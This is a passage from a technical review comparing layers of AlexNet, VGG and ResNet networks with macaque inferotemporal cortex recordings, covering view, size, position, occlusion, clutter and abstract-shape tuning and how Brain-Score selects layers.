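Neurons in the middle patches, ML and MF, respond to particular views. Those further forward in AL mostly treat left and right views alike, and those in AM, further forward still, respond to a person's identity with little regard to view. Tripp compared the patches with AlexNet's last three layers using a measure called tuning depth:

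depth = (response to front view − response to profile) / (response to front view + response to profile)

Depth is closer to zero in AM than in the patches behind it, and in AlexNet it was closest to zero in the last layer. This suggests a match between AM and the last layer. The distribution of depth had several peaks in the other two layers but not in any of the patches.

This is weak support for the last layer, however, because tuning depth has no clear meaning there. Tripp plotted units in the last layer with responses greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability, so he was presumably using the scores before the softmax. Adding the same number to all the scores does not change the network's probabilities, but it does change tuning depth. For example, scores of 6 for the front view and 2 for the profile give a depth of 0.5, but adding 10 to every score reduces the depth to 0.14.

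Raman and Hosoya made a more thorough comparison but left out the last layer. They repeated four published experiments on face-selective units in AlexNet-style networks trained on faces, photographs or flowers, and in a 16-layer network trained on faces. The highest layers they tested matched AM reasonably well on several properties. For example, they measured how similar each unit's preferences among faces were in front and profile views. In their face-trained AlexNet, the average correlation rose from 0.08 in the first layer to 0.22 in the penultimate layer, compared with 0.31 in AM.

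No layer matched ML on every property. The middle layers came closest to its tuning for view and identity, but the lowest layers came closest to its preference for a face's shape over its surface appearance. Raman and Hosoya found the same pattern when they changed the number of layers or filters.

Farzmahdi and colleagues compared RDMs from an ImageNet-trained AlexNet with recordings from the same patches. The middle patches matched the last convolutional layers best, AL matched the third-last layer, and AM matched the fully connected layers. Raman and Hosoya, however, found that AL correlated at 0.51 with the third and fifth layers of their face-trained network and at only 0.36 with the penultimate layer. They used only face-selective units and included views from above, below and behind, whereas Farzmahdi and colleagues used whole layers and only views from left to right. The match between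 AL and the third-last layer may therefore depend on these choices. In both studies, AM resembled the fully connected layers, so the layer that best matches recordings from the front of IT may not be the best match for those from its middle.

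## Size, position, occlusion and clutter in the last three layers

Tripp also measured how units in the same three layers respond when an object changes size or position, is partly hidden, or appears beside a second object. The layer that best matches IT differs from one property to another, and for several properties no layer matches closely.

### Size

Ito, Tamura and colleagues (1995), in *Size and position invariance of neuronal responses in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, worked out which features each cell in anterior IT needed in order to respond, and then varied the size and position of the stimulus. A neuron's size tuning can be summarised by its bandwidth in octaves:

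bandwidth = log₂(larger size / smaller size)

Size bandwidth is the number of octaves between the two sizes, one on either side of the best size, at which the response drops to half its peak. An octave is a doubling, so a neuron whose response halves at 2 and at 8 degrees has a bandwidth of two octaves. Because bandwidth depends only on the ratio of the two sizes, they can be measured in pixels or in degrees of visual angle.

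The most common bandwidth in IT was about 1.5 octaves. Tripp showed the networks pictures of a banana, a shoe and a car at many sizes, and selected the 200 units that responded most strongly to each object. In AlexNet the most common bandwidth was about 1 octave and the largest was 4.6. The distribution in VGG-16 was also similar to that in IT. Tripp counts this among the closest similarities he found.

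The upper end of the IT distribution is uncertain, however. Ito and colleagues report that 21% of their cells responded over more than four octaves, and for some neurons the tested sizes did not extend to the points where the response halved. Tripp also gives a single histogram for each network without naming the layer, so bandwidth does not help us choose between layers.

Bandwidth describes the response to one object, so it does not show whether a neuron keeps its preferences among shapes when the shapes change size. Ito and colleagues found that IT neurons mostly do. For a detailed comparison, Tripp used one example neuron's responses to six shapes at three sizes, published by Schwartz, Desimone and colleagues in 1983. The order of the shapes by response strength was roughly the same at every size, and every shape produced its strongest response at the same size.

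These are two separate requirements, as a small example shows:

| | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons, small shapes | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Neuron 1, large shapes | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Neuron 2, large shapes | 15 | 30 | 35 |

Neuron 1 responds 1.5 times as strongly to the large version of every shape as to the small version, so its two curves correlate perfectly. Neuron 2's curves still correlate at 0.89, but it responds more strongly to the small version of shape 3.

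In each layer, Tripp tested the first 64 units with a peak response above 2. Many units in AlexNet's penultimate layer had curves with an average correlation above 0.75, and the other layers of both networks gave similar results. In every layer, however, average correlations were well below that of the IT neuron, and only a small fraction of units preferred the same size for all the shapes.

No layer therefore matches the example neuron, but one neuron is a poor standard for a population, especially if researchers published it because it was unusually clear. Op de Beeck and Vogels (2000), in *Spatial Sensitivity of Macaque Inferior Temporal Neurons*, give some idea of how common size preferences are. They tested each of 20 neurons with one shape at four sizes, and size significantly affected the responses of 15. With only one shape per neuron, they could not tell whether a neuron's preferred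 size stays the same when the shape changes.

Networks do resemble IT in the kinds of image change they tolerate best. Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, adjusted changes of size, position and rotation so that each altered the image by a comparable amount. IT neurons generalised more strongly across size and position than across rotation, and deep networks showed a similar order. The networks' weaker tolerance to size changes in Tripp's test is thus a difference of degree.

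About 7% of IT neurons are sensitive to the relative size of two parts, responding more similarly than expected when both grow or shrink together. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, found this effect in the later layers of VGG-16, but it was far smaller than in IT. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, tested the penultimate layers of newer convolutional networks and vision transformers and found the effect almost absent.

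### Position

Op de Beeck and Vogels mapped the receptive fields of 72 neurons in anterior IT. They chose the most effective of 30 or 50 shapes for each neuron and showed it at 56 positions, four degrees apart. They defined receptive field size as the square root of the area in which the response was at least half its maximum. Sizes averaged 10.3 degrees and ranged from 2.8 to about 26.

Most neurons' responses peaked at a single position and declined smoothly around it. A two-dimensional bell curve explained 62% of the variance on average. Measurement noise would have limited this to about 74% even if every receptive field had been exactly bell-shaped. The preferred positions were rarely more than four degrees from the centre of gaze and tended to be on the side of the visual field opposite the recorded hemisphere.

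Tripp moved pictures of a staple, a shoe, a car and a banana horizontally across a grey background. Many units in AlexNet's penultimate layer had roughly bell-shaped curves, and most preferred the centre, as in IT. He then compared the spread of these preferences with the width of the curves:

relative spread = standard deviation of preferred positions / average width of the tuning curves

If the relative spread is close to zero, all the units have nearly the same preferred position, so comparing their responses reveals little about where the object is. The relative spread in the last layer of both AlexNet and VGG-16 was much smaller than in IT, but it was similar to IT in AlexNet's penultimate layer and VGG-16's third-last layer. This fits the evidence from population readouts that training a classifier tends to remove position information from the last layer.

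Which layer matches best is less certain, because the width of a tuning curve depends on the size of the object. When Op de Beeck and Vogels remapped 13 neurons with larger stimuli, the average receptive field grew from 9 to 12 degrees, while the preferred positions shifted by about one degree. If the spread of preferred positions stays the same, this growth reduces it by a quarter relative to receptive field size. Tripp could only approximate the original stimuli, and objects of a different size might have made another layer the closest match.

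Preferred positions may also depend on what the picture shows. Op de Beeck and Vogels tested six neurons with two shapes each, and the preferred position differed by only 0.8 degrees on average in each direction. But *Spatiofeatural receptive field modeling of primate IT cortex neurons* reports that the receptive fields of face-selective recording sites shift with the type of picture. The relative spread measured with one set of abstract shapes may therefore not hold for photographs.

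Tripp used another example neuron from the 1983 study to test whether shape preferences hold when position changes. He showed the shapes at the centre and above, below, left and right of it. In the last and penultimate layers of both networks, the average correlations between the curves were similar to the neuron's. A substantial fraction of units also responded most strongly at the same position for all the shapes or all but one, as the neuron did.

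Tripp also cites an average over neurons from Op de Beeck and Vogels as support, but that average concerns preferences among *sizes*, which neurons tend to keep when the stimulus moves. The comparison for shapes is still based on a single neuron.

The last layer can match IT on this test but not on relative spread because units that all respond the same way to changes in position can keep their shape preferences perfectly and still provide almost no information about position. IT neurons keep their shape preferences and also differ in preferred position. AlexNet's penultimate layer is the only layer that resembles IT on both measures, and no layer of VGG-16 does.

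### Occlusion

In 1995, Kovács, Vogels and Orban recorded from IT neurons while monkeys looked at partly hidden shapes. The neurons kept their order of preference among the shapes but responded less strongly as more of each shape was hidden.

Tripp drew black outlines on a noisy background and hid 20%, 50% or 90% of the image behind randomly placed black squares. Here too, units tended to keep their order of preference among the shapes, but in every layer of both networks their responses fell much more than responses in IT did. With half the image hidden, units in VGG-16's penultimate layer responded weakly and almost equally to all the shapes.

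The images account for part of this difference. In the IT experiment, the shape appeared after the pattern that hid it, which helps separate the two. A network receives a single still image, and in Tripp's images the squares were the same colour as the outlines. When he made the shapes red, the responses fell less.

The networks' responses also fell less when the squares were blurred to imitate the moving pattern used in some of the IT trials, and AlexNet's responses became similar to those of IT neurons. However, with half of the shape hidden, IT neurons responded about equally whether the pattern moved or not, while the networks' responses depended on the blurring. AlexNet therefore matches IT only when the squares are blurred.

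IT may also have more time to process hidden parts. *Beyond core object recognition* reports recordings of the magnetic fields produced by people's brains. Objects could first be told apart from these signals after 79 milliseconds when fully visible, but only after 123 milliseconds when 60% hidden. The delay is consistent with recurrent processing, in which later activity feeds back into the same or earlier areas. AlexNet and VGG-16 have no such feedback. However, the signals do not come from IT alone, so they do not show that feedback causes the difference Tripp found.

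Jacob and colleagues tested whether networks treat a partly hidden shape as whole. To people, a square partly covering a disc looks similar to a square beside a whole disc, as if the hidden part were still there. A control image with an equivalent change in its flat outlines looks more different. Distances between responses in VGG-16 showed the opposite pattern in every layer, although the effect approached zero towards the output. Rajesh and colleagues found that some newer networks show the human effect, but much more weakly than people do. For this effect, both studies compared networks with people's performance in visual search, so the results do not show how IT neurons respond to the same displays.

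### Two objects at once

Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo (2005), in *Multiple Object Response Normalization in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, showed three monkeys small objects alone, in pairs and, for two of the monkeys, in threes. Each display lasted 100 milliseconds. They plotted the response to each pair against the sum of the responses to the two objects alone. The points lie on a line with a slope of 0.5 if a neuron averages the two responses, or 1 if it adds them.

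Across 79 neurons, the slope was 0.55 for pairs of objects. For three objects it was 0.37, close to the one-third that averaging predicts. An object that did not drive a neuron by itself could strongly reduce the neuron's response to a more effective object. Among the 34 most selective neurons, averaging explained a median of 63% of the explainable variance in the responses to pairs, compared with 67% for a line with a freely chosen slope and intercept.

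Tripp expressed the same comparison as an angle:

angle = arctan(response to the pair / sum of the responses to each object alone)

Suppose a neuron fires at 40 spikes per second for a cup and 10 for a shoe, a sum of 50. Its response to the two together could follow several rules:

| Rule | Response to cup and shoe | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 25 | 26.6° |
| Between average and sum | 35 | 35.0° |
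| Response to the cup alone | 40 | 38.7° |
| Sum of the two | 50 | 45.0° |

Tripp placed one of four pictures above the centre and one of four others below it, which gives 16 pairs. In all three layers of both networks, the average angle and the most common angle were between 26.6 degrees (averaging) and 45 degrees (addition). The units thus responded to a pair more strongly than the average of their responses to the two pictures alone, but less strongly than the sum.

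He concludes that normalisation is weaker in the networks than in IT. In normalisation, the combined activity of a group of neurons divides each neuron's response, so adding an object does not simply add to the response. But a unit that responds only to the more effective of the two objects also has an angle between 26.6 and 45 degrees, so the angle alone cannot distinguish weak normalisation from this kind of tolerance to clutter.

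The angle is also hard to interpret in the last layer. The softmax makes the categories compete, which should limit the response to two objects. If Tripp used the scores before the softmax, as he seems to have done for view tuning, there is no such competition, and the angle is as arbitrary as tuning depth in that layer.

Jacob and colleagues found a closer match in VGG-16, where the slope fell almost steadily through the later layers. Near the output it reached 0.60 for pairs, compared with 0.55 in IT, and 0.42 for triplets. On this evidence the last stages of the network match IT best, although their responses are still slightly too strong. Rajesh and colleagues found some averaging in the penultimate layer of every architecture they tested, including vision transformers.

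A slope near 0.5 is not enough to show that a layer works like IT. Jacob and colleagues measured a slope of exactly 0.5 in an untrained VGG-16, whose units responded almost identically to every image, with an average correlation of 0.98 between the responses to different images. If the cup, the shoe and the pair all produce a response of 20, the pair's response is automatically half the sum of the other two.

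Averaging is not universal in IT either. Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, recorded from a face patch and a body patch. Depending on the objects, their positions and their contrast, a neuron's response could follow the stronger object, follow the object on the opposite side from the recorded hemisphere, or be a weighted average. They explain this by normalisation among neighbouring neurons that prefer the same category. A simple version of the rule is

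R(A and B) = [N(A) × R(A) + N(B) × R(B)] / [N(A) + N(B)]

where R is the neuron's response and N is the response of its neighbours to each object alone. If the neighbours respond equally to both objects, the result is a plain average. In a face patch, they respond much more to a face than to a shoe, so the face has much more weight. With responses of 40 to a face and 10 to a shoe, and neighbours that respond nine times as strongly to the face, the neuron's response to both is 37. That corresponds to an angle of 36.5 degrees, within the range of Tripp's network units. The networks might therefore differ less from neurons in these patches than from those that Zoccolan and colleagues recorded.

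An average over many presentations can also hide changes from one moment to the next. A neuron that responds sometimes to one of two objects and sometimes to the other can have an intermediate average without ever combining them. *Multiple objects evoke fluctuating responses in several regions of the visual pathway* (2024) reports that pairs of stimuli produce fluctuating activity in the face patches MF and AL. Zoccolan and colleagues compared the distributions of spike counts with those expected if attention switched between the objects, and concluded that switching could not explain their results. Both findings may be right, since the two studies used different objects and recorded from different parts of IT. Units in AlexNet and VGG-16 give the same response every time an image appears, so they cannot fluctuate in this way.

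### Simplified images

IT neurons often respond to some of an object's features. *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex* (Tanaka, 2017) summarises earlier work by Tanaka's group, which found that single cells are selective for "moderately complex features". The experimenters began with the object that drove a cell best, then removed details step by step to find which features its response depended on. One cell responded as strongly to one striped ball on top of another as it did to a drawing of a striped cat.

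Tripp could not repeat this procedure, which relied on the experimenters' judgement. Instead, he used twelve published pairs of full and simplified images. He showed the networks the twelve full images and 56 others. For each of the twelve, he chose the units that responded to it at or near their maximum, then measured those units' responses to the simplified version.

For many of the twelve objects, Tripp found that a sizeable share of units responded at least as strongly to the simplified version as to the full image. The clearest exception was a person in a lab coat, simplified to a black circle above a white one. Few units in any layer responded as strongly to the circles as to the full image. As a control, Tripp also tested the units on simplified versions of the other objects. Some units responded strongly to those too, but in every layer a larger fraction did so for the matching version.

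This result is striking because the simplifications came from experiments on particular IT neurons, not from the networks. But it does not show which layer best matches IT. There is also no corresponding percentage for IT, since the experimenters looked for simplified images that kept each cell's response high. A layer in which more units respond to the simplified images is therefore not necessarily more like IT.

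### The closest layer for each property

The table gives the results of Tripp's comparisons, including those for selectivity and view tuning. "None" means every layer differed clearly from the IT reference.

| Property | IT reference | Closest layer in AlexNet | Closest layer in VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity relative to sparseness | 674 neurons | None | None |
| Tuning to views of a bent wire | 61 view-tuned neurons | Third-last, but with two peaks | None |
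| Size bandwidth | Distribution over neurons | Similar to IT, layer not named | Similar to IT, layer not named |
| Shape preference across sizes | **Single example neuron** | None | None |
| Spread of preferred positions relative to tuning width | 72 neurons | Penultimate | Third-last |
| Shape preference across positions | **Single example neuron** | Last and penultimate | Last and penultimate |
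| Loss of response under occlusion, black shapes and sharp-edged squares | Published IT responses | None | None |
| Loss of response under occlusion, blurred squares | Published IT responses | Similar to IT, no layer singled out | None |
| Response to two objects | 79 neurons | None | None; later layers closest in Jacob and colleagues' test |
| Response to simplified images | Twelve image pairs, no percentage for IT | No layer singled out | No layer singled out |

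## Abstract shapes and the deepest convolutional layers

Neuroscientists have long studied IT with flat, abstract shapes, many of which evoke selective responses in its neurons. Networks trained on photographs have no such shapes in their training data, which makes the shapes a demanding test of whether a layer resembles IT. In AlexNet, fc6 and fc7 tie for the best match to monkey IT on object photographs, but when Kalfas and colleagues used abstract shapes, the deepest convolutional layers matched best.

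### Sixty-four shapes

The recordings came from a 2005 experiment by Kayaert, Biederman and Vogels. Two monkeys looked at a fixed point while 64 shapes appeared there for 200 milliseconds each, at a size of about seven degrees. The 119 neurons were all in anterior IT, and each responded significantly more to some shapes than to others. The shapes form four groups of 16:

- regular shapes, with at least one axis of symmetry
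- irregular shapes with complex outlines
- irregular shapes with simple, curved outlines
- straight-edged versions of those curved shapes

A curved shape and its straight-edged version share most of their pixels, but IT neurons distinguish them more strongly than they distinguish two irregular curved shapes, whose pixels differ much more. IT neurons also respond very differently to two regular shapes that differ in a feature such as whether their sides are parallel. A layer whose responses mainly reflect pixel differences will therefore order these pairs by dissimilarity in nearly the opposite way from IT.

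Kalfas and colleagues computed an RDM for every layer of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, which has three more convolutional layers than VGG-16. The best layers' rank correlations with IT averaged 0.58 with Euclidean distances and 0.64 with correlation-based distances. In both VGG networks, the match improved up to the deepest convolutional layers and then declined. By fc7 and fc8, it was not significantly different from the match in the first convolutional layer. The same was true of AlexNet, although its decline was more gradual.

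### What the controls rule out

Later layers could resemble IT more closely even without training, because receptive fields grow and pooling discards detail. To test this, Kalfas and colleagues repeated the comparison using networks with random weights. In these untrained networks, the RDMs changed little from layer to layer and resembled the pixel differences. The trained networks matched IT significantly better than the untrained ones in the deep convolutional layers, so training is responsible for the peak.

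Training made no significant difference to the match with IT in the early layers. It also made little difference in fc6, where it significantly improved the match only in AlexNet, and only with one of the two distance measures. So for these shapes, little of fc6's resemblance to IT comes from what the network learned. Training did improve the match in fc7 and fc8, but mainly because the untrained networks' match dropped sharply in those layers.

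The untrained networks also show that larger receptive fields are not enough to produce the match with IT, since their fields grow in the same way. Field size also cannot explain the decline after the convolutional layers, because every fully connected unit receives input from the whole image. Field size does have some effect, however. When Kalfas and colleagues halved the size of the shapes, the match began to rise at earlier layers, presumably because smaller fields could now take in a whole shape. The match in the VGG networks still peaked in the deep convolutional layers, at about the same level, and the drop in the fully connected layers remained. In AlexNet, the deep layers matched IT better with the smaller shapes.

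The peak is unlikely to come from a few unusual units, because a random tenth of the responsive units in AlexNet's best layer (315 units) matched about as well as all of them, and in VGG-19 about 100 units were enough. This also makes it unlikely that the convolutional layers do better just because they have more units than the fully connected ones. The match depends on only a few dimensions, since the three main directions of variation in AlexNet's best layer, or five in VGG-19's, reproduced it.

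The best layers came close to the noise ceiling but stayed below it, so noise in the recordings does not fully explain why they fell short of a perfect match. Noise also cannot explain the decline in the fully connected layers, because all layers were compared with the same neural data and ceiling.

### Human judgements and the category decision

In the 2005 experiment, 23 people had also sorted printed copies of the shapes into groups by similarity. The number of people who put two shapes in different groups served as the measure of their dissimilarity. People judged the change from curved to straight edges to be larger than the differences within the regular pairs, but in IT the two kinds of change had about the same effect.

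The late layers resembled the people. The curved–straight difference was significantly larger than the regular one in fc8 of VGG-19 and in fc7 and fc8 of VGG-16. Kalfas and colleagues then averaged the distances for each kind of comparison and correlated the averages. The correlation with IT was nearly perfect in the deep convolutional layers and fell after them, while the correlation with human judgements kept rising and approached 1 in the last layer. These correlations are less impressive than they sound because they come from only six averages for IT and five for people. Two of the six IT averages also measure the same curved–straight difference, once for each member of the pairs.

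This pattern suggests that IT represents shape at a stage before the category decision, and that people's judgements draw on something closer to that decision. Kalfas and colleagues point out that knowledge of categories can influence how people sort, even though sorting is not naming. The comparison is confounded by species, because the neurons were in monkeys and the judgements came from people.

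Evidence from photographs suggests that species is not the main reason. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) asked 16 people to arrange the object images from Kriegeskorte and colleagues' study on a screen, with similar objects close together. Human IT and monkey IT resembled each other more than either resembled the judgements. The judgements separated humans from other animals, and natural from man-made things, more strongly than IT did. AlexNet's fc7 exaggerates similar divisions on these images. So with photographs too, a late layer departs from IT partly in the direction of human judgement.

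### Silhouettes and a body patch

Kalfas, Kumar and Vogels (2017) had already found a peak in the convolutional layers by a different method, in *Shape Selectivity of Middle Superior Temporal Sulcus Body Patch Neurons*. They recorded from a region of IT that responds more to bodies than to other objects and lies further back than the area where the 119 neurons were recorded.

The researchers chose shapes separately for each of 77 neurons. They began with 100 silhouettes of bodies, faces and objects, took the five that the neuron responded to most strongly, and deformed each into four new shapes. They showed these together with random shapes, picked effective shapes from the results to deform again, and continued for at least five rounds. They tested each neuron with 358 shapes on average, then used regression to predict the neuron's responses from each network layer.

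| Source of the prediction | Explainable variance explained (median) |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 56% |
| VGG-19, first convolutional layer | 62% |
| VGG-19, 13th convolutional layer (conv5.1) | 77% |
| VGG-19, last layer | 55% |

The noise correction divided by the square of the reliability, which raises scores more than the usual correction does. With the usual correction, the best figure would be roughly 71%, but the order of the layers would hardly change. AlexNet's best stage was surprisingly early, at the pooling step after the second convolutional layer, although layer 5 still did better than the unpooled output of layer 2.

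Kalfas, Kumar and Vogels suggest that the fully connected layers did worse because they depend too much on the categories in the training set, whereas the neurons carry little category information. Poor size tolerance does not explain the difference, because when the experimenters halved the size of the shapes, the fitted models' responses at the two sizes correlated about as well for the fully connected layers as for the deepest convolutional layers. For the pixel model, the median correlation between the two sizes was only 0.03.

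But the choice of stimuli may have helped the convolutional layers. For each neuron, every silhouette had the same area and position, and many were slight deformations of one another. Knowing exactly where each part of the outline lies helps predict responses to such a set. A convolutional layer keeps this information on its grid, and even the raw pixels did as well as the last layer. The 64 abstract shapes also stayed in one place. The MIT recordings used objects that varied in position, orientation and size, which makes exact outlines less useful.

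### Natural surfaces

AlexNet may not match IT particularly well at any layer when the pictures show no complete object. Wagatsuma, Hidaka and Tamura (2022), in *Analysis based on neural representation of natural object surfaces*, used 64 images of surfaces, eight each of stone, bark, leaves, flowers, fruit and vegetables, butterfly wings, feathers, and skin and fur. Tamura's group had recorded responses to these images from 691 neurons in V1, 494 in V4 and 294 in IT, in monkeys under analgesia and paralysis. Wagatsuma and colleagues trained AlexNet ten times from different starting weights and compared each layer's RDM with those of the three areas.

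V1 matched the first two layers best. From layer 3 onwards, V4 matched better than IT did, and the match to IT changed little from layer to layer. After one pass through the training photographs, V1 was the best match for every layer, so V4's lead depends on further training.

V4 and IT respond similarly to some of the patches, so a layer can match IT merely because it matches V4. Wagatsuma and colleagues separated the two with a partial correlation:

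r(layer, IT without V4) = (r_LI − r_VI × r_LV) / √[(1 − r_VI²)(1 − r_LV²)]

where r_LI, r_LV and r_VI are the correlations between the RDMs of the layer and IT, the layer and V4, and V4 and IT. Suppose a layer correlates at 0.3 with V4 and 0.2 with IT, and the two areas correlate at 0.5. The partial correlation with IT is then only 0.06, while the one with V4, after removing IT, is 0.24. In the real data, the match to IT rose through the layers after the removal of V1's contribution, but stayed nearly flat after the removal of V4's. What the later layers gain in similarity to IT therefore seems to be mostly something that IT has in common with V4.

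The comparison between areas is less reliable than the comparison between layers. Wagatsuma and colleagues did not correct for differences in noise, and they had fewer neurons in IT than in V4. Both problems could lower the scores for IT, but they affect every layer equally, so they do not explain why no layer stands out.

Wagatsuma and colleagues offer two reasons why their results differ from those of studies with photographs. The drugs may have slightly altered responses in IT, although earlier work found that neurons there keep their selectivity under such conditions. The patches also lack the outlines of objects, which IT may depend on. AlexNet depends on them less, and all ten copies recognised a strawberry and a zebra from their surfaces alone. Some AlexNet units individually resemble V4 neurons, which may partly explain the strength of V4. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology'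 reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, found units tuned to the curvature of an object's boundary. For some of these units, particularly in the middle layers, the photographs that drew the strongest responses fit this tuning.

### Stimuli, subregion or measure

| Stimuli | Part of IT | Measure | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of isolated objects | Anterior | RDM | fc6 and fc7 in AlexNet |
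| Abstract shapes | Anterior | RDM | Deepest convolutional in VGG-16 and VGG-19; deep convolutional in AlexNet |
| Silhouettes | Middle body patch | Regression | conv5.1 in VGG-19; second pooling step in AlexNet |
| Natural surfaces | IT | RDM | No clear peak in AlexNet |

The choice of measure is the least likely explanation for the difference between shapes and photographs. Convolutional layers matched best for shapes with both representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) and regression, and the best-matching layers differed between shapes and photographs even when RDMs were used for both.

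The abstract shapes and the object photographs were both tested on neurons from anterior IT, so the subregion does not explain the main difference either. It may still matter in other comparisons, since Raman and Hosoya found a reasonable match for the anterior face patch but not for the middle one. The good predictions in the middle body patch are consistent with this, because a regression can combine units whose individual tuning is unlike that of any neuron.

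The remaining possible explanation is the stimuli, which could matter in more than one way. The last layers closely reproduced human judgements of the same shapes, so their responses are orderly, though different from those of IT. If the shapes were too unfamiliar, the late layers might have responded to them arbitrarily. Tripp's simplified images also drove many late units as strongly as the full pictures did.

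Other experiments give little sign that unfamiliar images favour earlier layers in general:

- Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, fitted ResNet-50 to V4 responses to rendered objects and then predicted responses to synthetic patterns. The best layer for the patterns was on average 1.29 layers *later* than the best one for new pictures of objects.
- Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, tested models of macaque visual cortex, mainly IT, on photographs with, for example, more saturated colours than those used for fitting. Predictivity fell to between 20% and 66% of its usual level with penultimate layers, and it also fell substantially with intermediate ones.
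- Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 networks with human brain scans. Later layers matched higher visual areas in eight of the networks for artificial objects, and also in eight for real ones.

A more plausible reason is that the abstract shapes belong to no categories. IT separates faces, bodies and inanimate objects, and a late layer that captures some of these divisions matches IT better when the images are photographs. With abstract shapes, no category match offsets the layer's distortions of shape similarity. Images without surface detail also leave out part of what drives IT. *Effect of silhouetting and inversion on view invariance* reports that IT neurons' preferences among 24 natural objects correlated at only 0.34 with their preferences among the silhouettes.

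Convolutional layers also do well with other stimuli, so the absence of categories cannot be the whole explanation. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* used regression on a different set of macaque recordings and found that conv5_1 fit IT best, with fc6 about equal. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category* compared VGG-19 with recordings from electrodes in human visual cortex and found the highest match in layers 12 to 15, all of them convolutional.

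The studies also differ in the networks they tested. AlexNet's fully connected layers matched inferotemporal cortex only slightly better than its convolutional layers on photographs, and with abstract shapes they did worse, but by a smaller margin than in the VGG networks. The sharp drop after the convolutional layers appeared in VGG-16 and VGG-19, which Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte did not test on their photographs.

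## Where the best match falls in deeper networks

AlexNet and VGG-16 end in three fully connected layers, so the penultimate layer in both is fully connected. In most later convolutional networks, the only fully connected layer is the output, and the layer before it averages each feature map over the image. Comparing IT with the penultimate layer therefore tests a different kind of layer in these networks.

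### The penultimate layer of a residual network

A residual network, or ResNet, consists of blocks of two or three convolutional layers. Each block has a skip connection, which adds the block's input to its output. In ResNet-50, the last block produces a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 filters. The network then averages each filter's responses over the 49 points of the grid:

z_k = [a_k(1) + a_k(2) + … + a_k(49)] / 49

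These 2,048 averages are the penultimate layer, and each category score is a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

To see what the average removes, suppose the grid has only two points, top and bottom, and the network has one filter for eyes and one for mouths:

| Picture | Eye filter (top, bottom) | Mouth filter (top, bottom) | Averages (eye, mouth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes above mouth | 8, 0 | 0, 6 | 4, 3 |
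| Mouth above eyes | 0, 8 | 6, 0 | 4, 3 |
| Both at the top | 8, 0 | 6, 0 | 4, 3 |

The averages show which features are present, but not where they are or how they are arranged. A real network loses less spatial information than this suggests, because each unit in the last block receives input from much of the image. A single filter can respond to eyes above a mouth, and information about that arrangement remains after averaging.

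A ResNet's penultimate layer averages each of the last block's 2,048 channels over the grid, so any weighted sum of these averages is also a weighted sum of the block's 100,352 values. Given enough images, a linear regression from the last block therefore cannot predict IT worse than one from the penultimate layer. Likewise, fc8 in AlexNet cannot predict IT better than fc7, because its values are weighted sums of fc7's. This limit does not apply to AlexNet's penultimate layer relative to its last convolutional layer, because rectifiers lie between them. Since IT carries information about position, which averaging discards, there is good reason to expect a ResNet's last block to predict IT better than its penultimate layer does.

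### How Brain-Score chooses and fits a layer

Brain-Score avoids deciding in advance which layer to use. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, introduced it as a combined measure of how well a network matches neural recordings and behaviour. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, describe the procedure for IT, which uses 2,560 of the MIT pictures and the 168 IT sites:

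1. Record a layer's responses to the pictures and reduce them to 1,000 principal components, the directions in which they vary most.
2. For each site, fit a partial least squares regression with 25 components on 90% of the pictures.
3. Predict the responses to the other 10%, and repeat with a different tenth each time until every picture has had its turn.
4. Correlate predictions with recordings, and take the median over sites as the layer's score.

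The network's IT score is that of its most predictive layer.

Partial least squares builds a few weighted sums of the layer's responses and predicts the site from those. It chooses the first sum, t, to have the largest possible covariance with the site's response, y, while keeping the length of the weight vector at one:

cov(t, y) = corr(t, y) × sd(t) × sd(y)

It then removes what this sum explains and finds the next one, up to a total of 25. A direction in the layer can therefore get a large weight either because it correlates strongly with the site or because it varies a lot. Suppose a site's responses have a standard deviation of 1. One direction, for shape, correlates with them at 0.8 and has a standard deviation of 1. A second direction, for position, is uncorrelated with the first, correlates with the responses at 0.3 and has a standard deviation of 4. The covariances are 0.8 and 1.2,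 so the first sum gives more weight to position, although shape predicts the site better. Later sums can correct this, but with thousands of directions and only 25 sums, directions that vary little may still get too little weight.

Unlike an ordinary regression, the method cannot amplify faint signals without penalty. Two layers with the same information can therefore get different scores, and a ResNet's last block is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the average.

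Researchers also do not always look for a separate layer for IT. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) notes that many Brain-Score entries report a single best layer for several visual areas. Its model uses one early convolutional layer of Inception-v3 for every area, chosen after testing each candidate block against each area. But the input images were only 64 × 64 pixels, which left the later layers with very few grid points and may have favoured an early layer.

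### Layer by layer in ResNet-18

*Improving Unsupervised Task-driven Models of Ventral Visual Stream via Relative Position Predictivity* gives scores for the separate blocks of ResNet-18, a smaller residual network with eight blocks. This 2025 study trained the network without category labels, by contrastive learning. The network receives two altered versions of the same picture, for example with different crops and colours, and learns to respond similarly to both and differently to other pictures. A second copy also learned to judge where one quarter of a picture lies relative to another. A partial least squares regression then predicted the MIT recordings from each block:

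| Block | IT score, contrastive learning only | IT score, with the position task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.322 |
| 2 | 0.344 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 0.408 | 0.416 |
| 4 | 0.436 | 0.453 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.486 |
| Best of blocks 6 to 8 | 0.477 | 0.493 |

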